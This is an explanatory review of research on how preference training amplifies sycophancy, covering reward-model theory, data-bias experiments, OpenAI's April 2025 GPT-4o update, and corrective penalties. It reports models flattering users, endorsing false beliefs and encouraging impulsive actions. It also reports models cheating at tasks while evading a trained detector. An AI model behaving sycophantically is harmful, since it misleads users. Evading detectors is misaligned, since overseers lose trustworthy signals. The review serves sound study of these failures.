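In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia analyse when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. In their theory, a small tilt toward agreement can grow a great deal during training. A tilt toward correction can also grow, in which case stronger optimisation makes the model less sycophantic.

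### When optimisation increases agreement

Take a prompt in which the user believes something false, like the baker whose budget leaves out the rent. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let p be the starting policy's probability of agreeing. Under the exact solution for the trained policy,

new agreement rate − p = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov and Z are the covariance and the average of exp(r/β), both taken over answers drawn from the starting policy. The new agreement rate is the average of A × exp(r/β) over those same answers, divided by Z. Subtracting p, written as pZ/Z, leaves the covariance divided by Z. Since Z is positive, agreement rises exactly when it correlates positively with exp(r/β) under the starting policy.

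The result is easier to use in terms of odds:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁/m₀

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among correcting answers. When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the agreement rate is approximately

(1/β) × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

So under weak pressure, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher mean reward.

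Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 times in 100, which gives it a score 0.20 higher in the Bradley-Terry formula. For simplicity, suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same score and all correcting answers have the same score. Then m₁/m₀ is exp(0.20/β), and the model ends up agreeing at these rates:

| Starting rate | Raters' choices, agreeing to correcting | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 5 | 1/β = 10 |
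|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55 to 45 | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 55 to 45 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 90% | 55 to 45 | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 30% | 45 to 55 | 26% | 14% | 5% |

In the first row, a small tilt toward agreement turns a model that corrects most false beliefs into one that endorses most of them. In the last row, the tilt is equally small but toward correction, and the model almost stops agreeing with them.

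The starting rate matters just as much. A model that starts out agreeing with the user 1% of the time still corrects the user 93% of the time under the strongest pressure in the table. Shapira and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the term p(1 − p), which is close to zero when a model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes. This makes the first two explanations for sycophancy easier to reconcile, because pretraining and SFT set the odds of agreeing and preference training then multiplies them.

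Scores vary widely among both agreeing and correcting answers. The best answers in each group matter more as optimisation pressure (1/β) increases, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers are clumsy and score 0, and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher mean reward (1 against 0.15), so a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time rises to 37% at 1/β = 1. At 1/β = 2 it falls to 13%, because the excellent corrections now have the most influence. A few exceptionally appealing agreeing answers can have the opposite effect. Sharma and colleagues' sycophantic answers, each the best of 4,096 attempts, were of that sort.

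### What raters' choices have to look like

Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, can't create a reward gap between the groups. Only mixed pairs can. For each mixed pair, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the tilt on a prompt as

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, B equals the difference in mean reward, so weak pressure increases agreement if B is positive.

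B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most mixed comparisons, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers politely approve the baker's budget, and raters prefer these to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth also urges the baker to resign today, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters therefore prefer agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the polite answers and −4.60 for the reckless one, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

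This exception applies only when optimisation is very weak. In this example, agreement falls slightly while 1/β is below about 0.1. Above that, it rises, because training mostly eliminates the reckless answer and keeps the polite ones. At 1/β = 1, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree 37% of the time.

Another complication is that real choices rarely fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers still get the higher mean reward if

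B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average difference between the true P and the reward model's prediction of it, and both always lie between δ and 1 − δ. If those limits are 20% and 80%, a 55-to-45 tilt passes the test as long as ε is below about 3 percentage points. With larger errors, the result could go either way. In one four-answer example in the paper, B is +0.32 but the learned gap is −0.07.

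### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers. All three were trained on human comparisons and had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

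Agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. That is a large share of prompts on which to reward a mistake, but corrections scored higher on most prompts. If these reward models are typical, optimisation should make many answers more truthful.

The 30% to 40% figure is only a rough guide. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, and the researchers acknowledge that a reward model could have scored responses higher for an encouraging or assertive tone. They didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contained no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example question asks for the model's favourite colour.

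The researchers then used best-of-N selection to test whether the tilt predicts behaviour. A model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger N favours high-scoring answers more strongly, much as a larger 1/β does. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With N = 16, the factor is 16 for the top-scoring answer and about 0.0005 for a median one.

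As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and decreased where it favoured correction. This supports the theory, but it isn't a demanding test, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The main new finding is that a tilt measured on answers written to specification also applies to answers a different model writes on its own.

A version of that second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version across the full set of prompts. This seems odd when most prompts favour correction. One possible reason is that the average depends on how large each gap was and how undecided the model was, and a count of prompts leaves out both. The developers of the PPO version may also have used a different reward model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the theory.

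### Altering the data on purpose

The most direct way to test amplification is to add a bias to preference data and see how much of it reaches the model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, removed those containing the format being studied, and added a small number of pairs in which the answers differed only in that format, always marking the formatted answer as chosen. They then tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format.

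| Biased pairs added | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

When biased pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. So few pairs probably had such a large effect because nothing in the data opposed them. They all favoured lists, the two answers in each pair differed only in format, and the researchers had removed other examples of lists. A preference for agreement in ordinary data is weaker and competes with a preference for accuracy, so 500 pairs that favour flattery might have a much smaller effect.

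The bias also reached the trained chat models. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. All four reward models made Llama use more bold text and lists, even the one trained after the biased pairs had been deleted.

The effect was larger when the model kept learning from its own new answers. Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh answers, made a model about as biased after 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did after 60,000, and further rounds increased the bias. PPO also produced more bias than ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues explain that adding a list raises a score more easily than improving the content does, and a model that keeps generating new answers has more chances to be rewarded for doing so.

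Agreeing with the user is about as easy as adding a list, so the result may help explain why DPO often seems harmless in studies that compare training stages. For example, Yang and colleagues tested only models trained on fixed pairs, and online training on the same preferences might have had more effect.

As an example of realistic settings, Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO and started PPO at 0.01. At 0.01, the formula would multiply the odds in the 55-to-45 example by about 500 million. The change in practice is far smaller because real training stops long before it reaches the exact solution and never fits it perfectly. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

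#### Agreement

The best experiment on altered data and agreement comes from Blank and colleagues, who nearly eliminated OLMo 3's sycophancy by swapping the labels on pairs written by a large and a small model. They also trained 15 copies of the model, or students, on answers from different pairs of teacher models. They could largely predict a student's sycophancy from

ln(sycophancy rate of the chosen teacher / sycophancy rate of the rejected teacher)

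which explained 76% of the variation between students. The logarithm comes from DPO itself. When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. A student that learns this reward becomes more like the first teacher and less like the second, including in ways that have nothing to do with why the developers preferred the first.

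Training followed a reward that favoured giving in, which agrees with one half of Shapira and colleagues' theory. But the visible tilt in the data didn't predict that reward, which complicates the other half. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a true premise, it was chosen 87.3% of the time, whereas answers that endorsed a false premise usually lost. By that measure, the student should have learned to agree when the user was right and to object when the user was wrong, so an auditor who calculated B from these pairs would have predicted the wrong result.

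The hidden bias also builds up more slowly than the bias toward lists. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 randomly selected pairs to make a student as sycophantic as the official DPO model, so developers could discard over 70% of the full dataset without reducing the sycophancy.

In these experiments, the two teachers differ in other ways besides sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses a more tightly controlled design. Its training data consist of 1,000 pairs based on trivia questions, with chosen answers that disagree with users who are wrong. The set also includes users with the opposite opinion, so that a model can't succeed by always disagreeing. As a placebo, another copy of the model trains on the same pairs with the labels shuffled, so any effect must come from the training procedure rather than from a preference. The same design could test the amplification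 formula if researchers set the labels to favour agreement 55 to 45 and measured how often the model agreed.

#### Tone

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment on real users that bears on tone. People can leave heart reactions on messages from Meta's chatbot, though only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety.

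The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They assigned users to a version at random, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the zero-weight version, and the one with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. When the researchers read the answers, the most visible change was a tone they describe as "more positive and bubbly".

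The models also started adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so goodbyes and hearts tend to occur together. The reward model learned that association, and the chatbots then learned to say goodbye for no reason, which could happen even if no user liked the needless goodbyes.

Because the versions differed only in one weight, the experiment is good evidence that optimising for users' reactions makes a model's tone more positive. The only evidence of repetition is the stock phrasing in those closing lines. The researchers judged tone by reading the answers rather than measuring it, and a cheerful answer can still correct the user. Helpfulness scores fell, and fell further with the higher weight, but they come from another reward model and don't show whether the chatbot endorsed more false beliefs.

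### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback seems to have made OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic as well as cheerful. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

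The fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

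The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of a user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

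A made-up example shows how this could happen without a dramatic change in anyone's preferences. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 higher for correction than for agreement, and the reward from user feedback is 0.2 higher for agreement. The total is then 0.1 higher for correction. With 1/β = 10, a model that agrees 30% of the time before training agrees 14% of the time afterwards. If the developers halve the weight of the primary reward while users' preferences stay the same, the total is 0.05 higher for agreement, and the same model agrees 41% of the time after training.

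OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts.

That trial was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI says its trials measure things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, direct comparisons and usage. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their reactions will do well in a test that counts the same reactions. The Meta team's proposal to screen new models with its heart predictor has a similar weakness. Across ten earlier models, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts, but predicting which responses users will like doesn't show whether those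 responses are good. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the predictor only alongside checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

The GPT-4o episode is evidence about user feedback rather than about datasets such as HelpSteer or HH-RLHF. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs up or down is usually reacting to one answer, with no other answer to compare it with and no guidelines to follow. The user also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes feedback more sycophantic. Someone with a false belief will tend to think an answer endorsing it is correct, even if they don't like flattery. A rater who didn't write the prompt may not hold that belief.

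If anything, the episode is slight evidence in favour of OpenAI's other training signals, since the company says its primary reward had been restraining sycophancy. But OpenAI doesn't say what that reward consisted of. It calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

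### A penalty on agreement

Developers can't easily change what people like, so Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. On prompts where the user is wrong, they would subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees:

corrected reward = r − λA, with λ = max(0, β ln(m₁/m₀))

This is the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate. In the 55-to-45 example it is 0.20, the size of the reward gap. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training is unchanged. The researchers prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement on a prompt, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. The model can therefore still learn which corrections are clearer or kinder.

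The method stops amplification but doesn't remove the sycophancy a model already has. A model that agrees with 30% of false beliefs after SFT would still agree with 30% of them. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. That would keep average agreement from rising, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

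Shapira and colleagues didn't test the correction, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a rougher version in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's activations, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

For the test, a chat model reviewed 300 poems after the user had said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing about it. GPT-4 judged which reviews were most positive. An unbiased reviewer's tone shouldn't depend on the user's opinion. The researchers used best-of-N selection, which generates N reviews per prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, with N up to 32. As N increased, the user's opinion influenced the reviews more with the ordinary reward but less with the penalty.

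So a penalty can work, at least for one kind of sycophancy and one way of applying pressure. But Papadatos and Freedman chose the penalty's strength by a rule of thumb, and Shapira and colleagues consider it an open question whether a minimal penalty would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than a rougher one.

The hardest part is detecting the behaviour, though a program can simply count lists. Zhang and colleagues used such counts to train a reward model with separate scores for quality and formatting, then kept only the quality score. The model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, with no loss of accuracy on a standard test of reward models.

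Agreement is much harder to recognise, because a detector has to check whether the user is wrong as well as whether the answer agrees. If it penalised agreement with true beliefs too, the model would learn to be contrary. Even the detailed grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* sometimes flagged acceptable answers. Optimisation also tends to favour answers that the detector misses. A model might stop saying "It adds up" and start praising the baker's careful planning, which implies the same thing.

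A penalty on visible agreement would do little to correct the hidden bias that Blank and colleagues found, because the training answers hardly differ in how much they agree with the user. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead penalised the model during DPO if its preference for the chosen answer depended on an internal representation of sycophancy. The model could still represent that an answer agreed with the user, but the penalty discouraged it from preferring the answer for that reason.

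The method reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, preserved their general abilities, and required no changes to the preference data. Methods that altered only the data or the loss had failed.

Training against a detector can also make it less reliable. In separate experiments on models that cheat at tasks, Fel and colleagues found that the original detector became much worse when training could directly alter the activations it read, even though the models cheated less. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model could detect the cheating again, and refitting also worked in the sycophancy experiments. Developers who use such a penalty would therefore need to keep refitting their detector, or its failure could lead them to think the model is honest.

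## Whether AI raters and reward models share or worsen the tilt

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do, as in UltraFeedback and the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Even when people make the comparisons, RLHF optimises a reward model's prediction of their choices. Both AI raters and reward models could therefore weaken or strengthen a tilt toward agreement.

There are good reasons to expect AI judges, meaning language models that compare or score answers, to reduce the tilt. An AI judge has no personal stake in the answer and often has more knowledge than a crowdworker without internet access. A developer can also give it explicit criteria to apply to every answer. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, whose instructions specifically covered inappropriate agreement, rarely differed from human judges.

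AI judges are mostly chat models. Cheng and colleagues found that eight chat models validated users' feelings in 76% of their answers to requests for advice, compared with 22% for people. Models that write this way may also give high scores to similar answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward models inherit a link between agreement and reward. Explicit criteria also carry a risk, because a judge told to reward "supportive" answers might penalise one that points out a problem.

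### Isolating flattery from everything else

For a fair comparison, people and models should judge the same answers, and those answers should differ as little as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came close to this for five features of chatbot prose: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

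The researchers had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add one feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other because rewriting tends to make other, unintended changes, which would get mixed up with the effect of the feature if a rewrite were compared with the original. Since both texts were rewritten, most of those side effects should cancel out.

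Each feature had 100 questions. Those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o's instructions were to make the answer more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without going over the top. In the paper's illustration, a plain answer about exercise becomes one that begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" This is mostly validation with some prompt echo, and it needn't endorse anything false, so "flattery", the word in the paper's title, describes it better than "sycophancy".

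Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were online workers in the US and UK, except for vagueness, where the questions were about language research and the researchers did the judging themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the pairs to four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and to three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The researchers report how often each kind of rater chose the answer with more of the feature (skew) and how often a model disagreed with the human majority (miscalibration).

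The reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average, but the results varied too much across the five features for that average to be very useful. The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They chose the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the answer with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vague answer in about 61%, also far more often than people did.

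Flattery is the exception among the features people don't clearly favour. On this test, people chose the flattering answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, while the AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

The even split among people seems to reflect indecision more than firm disagreement. The paper scores agreement among raters as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, and the average for flattery was 74.1%. The vote was therefore unanimous in only about 22% of the pairs that had a majority, compared with the 25% expected if three raters had each tossed a coin.

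The reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on flattery therefore means little, since no model can predict near-even choices much better than chance. The AI judges' preference for flattery is harder to dismiss. Suppose a developer trained a reward model on the choices of a judge that preferred flattery 80 to 20. The score gap would be ln 4, or 1.39, about seven times the gap from a 55-to-45 split. With 1/β = 1, a model that initially flattered users 30% of the time would end up flattering them 63% of the time, compared with 34% under the 55-to-45 split.

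The three judges were asked only which response was better, so the result describes their default preferences, not how they would judge with a rubric. All three are also old, and newer models could be better or worse.

### What the reward models' training data show

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection that combines several preference datasets, including HelpSteer2. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

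They also measured how strongly each feature correlated with choices between the rewritten answers. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. They conclude that reward models can turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

Jargon fits this account fairly well. In ordinary data, answers with technical language win a little more than half the time, probably because they come from stronger models or address harder questions. Once the rewriting separates jargon from those advantages, people mostly reject it, but the reward models still score the answer with jargon higher nearly half the time. They seem to reward jargon partly because it accompanied expertise in their training data.

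Structure doesn't need this explanation, because people liked it just as much as the reward models did. The explanation doesn't extend to flattery either. The correlation between flattery and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, and the reward models' preferences on flattery ended up close to people's. This is evidence against reward models generally exaggerating whatever is in their data, since flattery would have been a good place to see it.

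Reward models may still favour agreement with false beliefs, which is a different behaviour. In Shapira and colleagues' study, reward models preferred agreement on a sizeable minority of prompts, but no people judged the same answers, so it is unclear whether human raters would have done so more or less often.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to only the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

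Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely moved. Nearly all the benefit came from two features:

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it (95% interval) | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
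|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The changes are in percentage points. A version trained on length, jargon and vagueness together did nearly as well. Its rate of choosing padded answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and its rate of choosing jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate.

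For flattery, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4% after the repair. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, since the models already chose flattery less often than people did and the repair made them choose it even less. Both intervals include zero, so the increase may not be real.

Whether a real drop would count as a failure depends on what the developer wants. Matching human judgments of vagueness is a sensible goal, because people could see that the vague answer was worse. But the human taste for flattery may itself be the problem, so a reward model that scored flattery lower than people do might be an improvement.

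A bigger worry is that the method teaches a reward model to penalize flattery everywhere. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a related fix in which a language model rates from 0 to 10 how much each answer "agrees with or flatters the user", and that rating is treated as a shortcut feature. The scale doesn't account for whether the user is right, so the fix could also lower the scores of answers that agree with a correct user.

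The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the repaired reward model, so its effect on chatbot behaviour is unknown. The repair didn't change the three commercial judges, which were the raters with the strong preference for flattery.

### People and AI judges on ordinary answers

Rewritten pairs isolate a feature, but they may exaggerate its importance in ordinary data, where answers differ in many ways at once. MultiPref allows a comparison of raters on ordinary answers. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of its roughly 10,000 pairs, so differences in prompts and answers can't explain differences between the raters.

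Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, non-experts and experts had similar preferences, and that GPT-4 Turbo's were the strongest. They scored how closely each trait was related to a rater's choices, with 0 meaning no relationship. Verbosity scored 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.30 to 0.32 for experts. Structured formatting scored 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.22 to 0.26 for people. The researchers suggest that AI judges, and to a lesser extent non-experts, rely on simpler rules of thumb.

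The five traits with the largest differences between raters all concern length, formatting or formality. The measure could hardly have shown a difference in how people and GPT-4 Turbo judge agreement, because it gives little weight to traits that seldom differ between the two answers in a pair. Only about 2% of MultiPref pairs had one answer that agreed more with something factually incorrect. Even if GPT-4 Turbo had picked that answer every time, the score would have been about 0.02, too small to reach the top five.

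Without that weighting, MultiPref's human raters chose the wrongly agreeing answer about 32% of the time in the few applicable pairs. The same method gives about 46% for PRISM and 65% for Chatbot Arena. There is therefore no single human standard for evaluating AI raters. An AI judge that chose such answers half the time would look more sycophantic than MultiPref's raters but less so than Chatbot Arena's voters.

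Comparisons across datasets are weak evidence about the effect of AI raters. Bian and colleagues found a smaller sentiment gap in UltraFeedback than in PRISM, but the two datasets differ in their prompts and answer lengths as well as their raters.

Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions is still the nearest thing to a direct comparison of crowdworkers and a reward model on false beliefs. Both usually preferred an explained correction to a sycophantic answer, so *Sweet Talkers* (2026) overstates the result a little when it summarises the study as showing that people and models trained on people's choices "frequently" prefer sycophancy to the truth. The reward model seems to have shared the crowdworkers' weakness on hard misconceptions, but the experiment gives little reason to think it was much worse.

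An AI judge can also pass on sycophancy without favoring it. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on only the half of its preference data that GPT-4.1 had judged, with answers from a pool of 23 open models. The model gave in to objections more often after this training, but the increase was less than half of that from the full dataset. They suggest the increase occurred because larger models write better answers and also tend to be more sycophantic, so a judge that picks the better answer tends to pick one from a more sycophantic model.

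If that is right, careful human raters choosing from the same pool would probably cause a similar increase. Blank and colleagues recommend AI judging with a large pool because they consider it safer than OLMo 3's other method, which used no rater.

### Criteria that reward support

Developers often give an AI judge a rubric. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tests what can happen when the rubric asks for a quality that sounds harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy or courtesy.

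The researchers picked 20 such values and had Claude Opus write a scoring rubric for each. Although their prompt didn't mention sycophancy, several rubrics treated support as agreement. The one for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also got a "suppressed" rubric that prioritised its opposite. For supportiveness, this meant expressing appropriate doubt and not avoiding difficult truths.

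They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF but none of the human votes. The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to a prompt, a judge scores each from 1 to 5 under the rubric, and each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (answer's score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight scores

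Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. Because the advantage is divided by the spread of scores in the group, a slight preference can affect training as much as a strong one. If seven answers score 4 and the most agreeable one scores 5, that answer gets the same advantage as it would if the other seven had scored 1. A judge that only mildly favours agreement can therefore have a large effect if it does so consistently.

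After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested every copy on about 3,300 messages containing claims that a model shouldn't simply accept. Copies trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the suppressed rubrics. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end, with no sign of levelling off. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

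The 3-point gap is small but unlikely to be noise, because the emphasised rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed one for all 20 values. If the rubrics made no difference, that would happen about once in a million tries.

Part of the gap arises because many of the suppressed rubrics included explicit instructions for the judge to reward correction. A copy trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. Compared with that copy, emphasising the values raised the rate by about 2 percentage points, and suppressing them lowered it by about 1.

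The researchers also chose the values to produce an effect. They started with 3,602 labels, had a Claude model rate how likely each was to encourage sycophancy, and then tested the 200 most promising. Before predicting which answer a judge who held the value would prefer, the model read a description of how that value might lead to sycophancy, which hinted at the expected answer. When the researchers repeated the training with 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. Emphasising "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising "clinical precision" or "realistic expectations" reduced it. The researchers therefore present the result as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in deployed systems. They tested one small model and one training algorithm.

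The experiment also doesn't compare AI raters with people, since an AI judge scored the answers under every rubric. A crowdworker with written instructions to penalise disagreement would probably penalise it too. The AI-specific problem arose earlier, when Claude Opus turned "supportiveness" into a rule against challenging the user. A developer who asks a model to write the criteria and doesn't read them closely could end up rewarding sycophancy even if no person or model preferred it.

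Better wording should help, and there is some evidence that it does, since 19 of the 20 suppressed rubrics brought inappropriate agreement below the neutral rate. But when the same researchers had three models apply their detailed sycophancy instructions to the same 28,402 answers from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 30.6% as inappropriate agreement, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 42.1%. A developer using those instructions as a penalty would be training against different amounts of agreement depending on which model judged the answers.

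## Whether raters prefer familiar wording and stock phrases

Raters could make a model repetitive by choosing answers with more familiar wording, even if they don't favor agreeable ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters do prefer familiar wording, and that this typicality bias is a major cause of sameness across samples. In the paper's opening example, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke.

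Raters may prefer familiar wording because people tend to like things more after seeing them many times, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. People also think less critically about information that fits what they already believe. A rater comparing two equally good coffee jokes might therefore pick the more conventional one without being able to say why.

This differs from the prompt echo that Bian and colleagues measured in PRISM and UltraFeedback, because the police report joke is very conventional but doesn't restate the request.

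### How a small bias could produce identical answers

The researchers use a base model's probabilities as a stand-in for familiarity, since pretraining teaches a model which wording is common. They then split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x)

Here q is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the typicality bias. (The paper adds a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out.) Putting this reward into the exact solution for the trained policy gives

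π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(α log π₀(y|x) / β) × exp(q(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Since exp(a log p) is p^a, the first two factors combine:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Training therefore raises each starting probability to a power greater than one, which favours answers that were already likely. Suppose the starting policy chooses among three equally good names for the bakery, and α is 0.6. The exponent is 2 when β = 0.6 and 7 when β = 0.1.

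| Name | Starting probability | After training, β = 0.6 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper's | 60% | 78% | 99.2% |
| The Corner Loaf | 30% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Second Rise | 10% | 2% | less than 0.001% |

With α = 0, the names would keep their starting probabilities at any β. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for requests with many good answers, such as jokes and stories. If Second Rise were a much better name, its higher q could outweigh the bias.

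A better reward model wouldn't correct raters' bias toward familiar wording, because it would reproduce that bias more accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the bias would persist no matter how much preference data developers collected.

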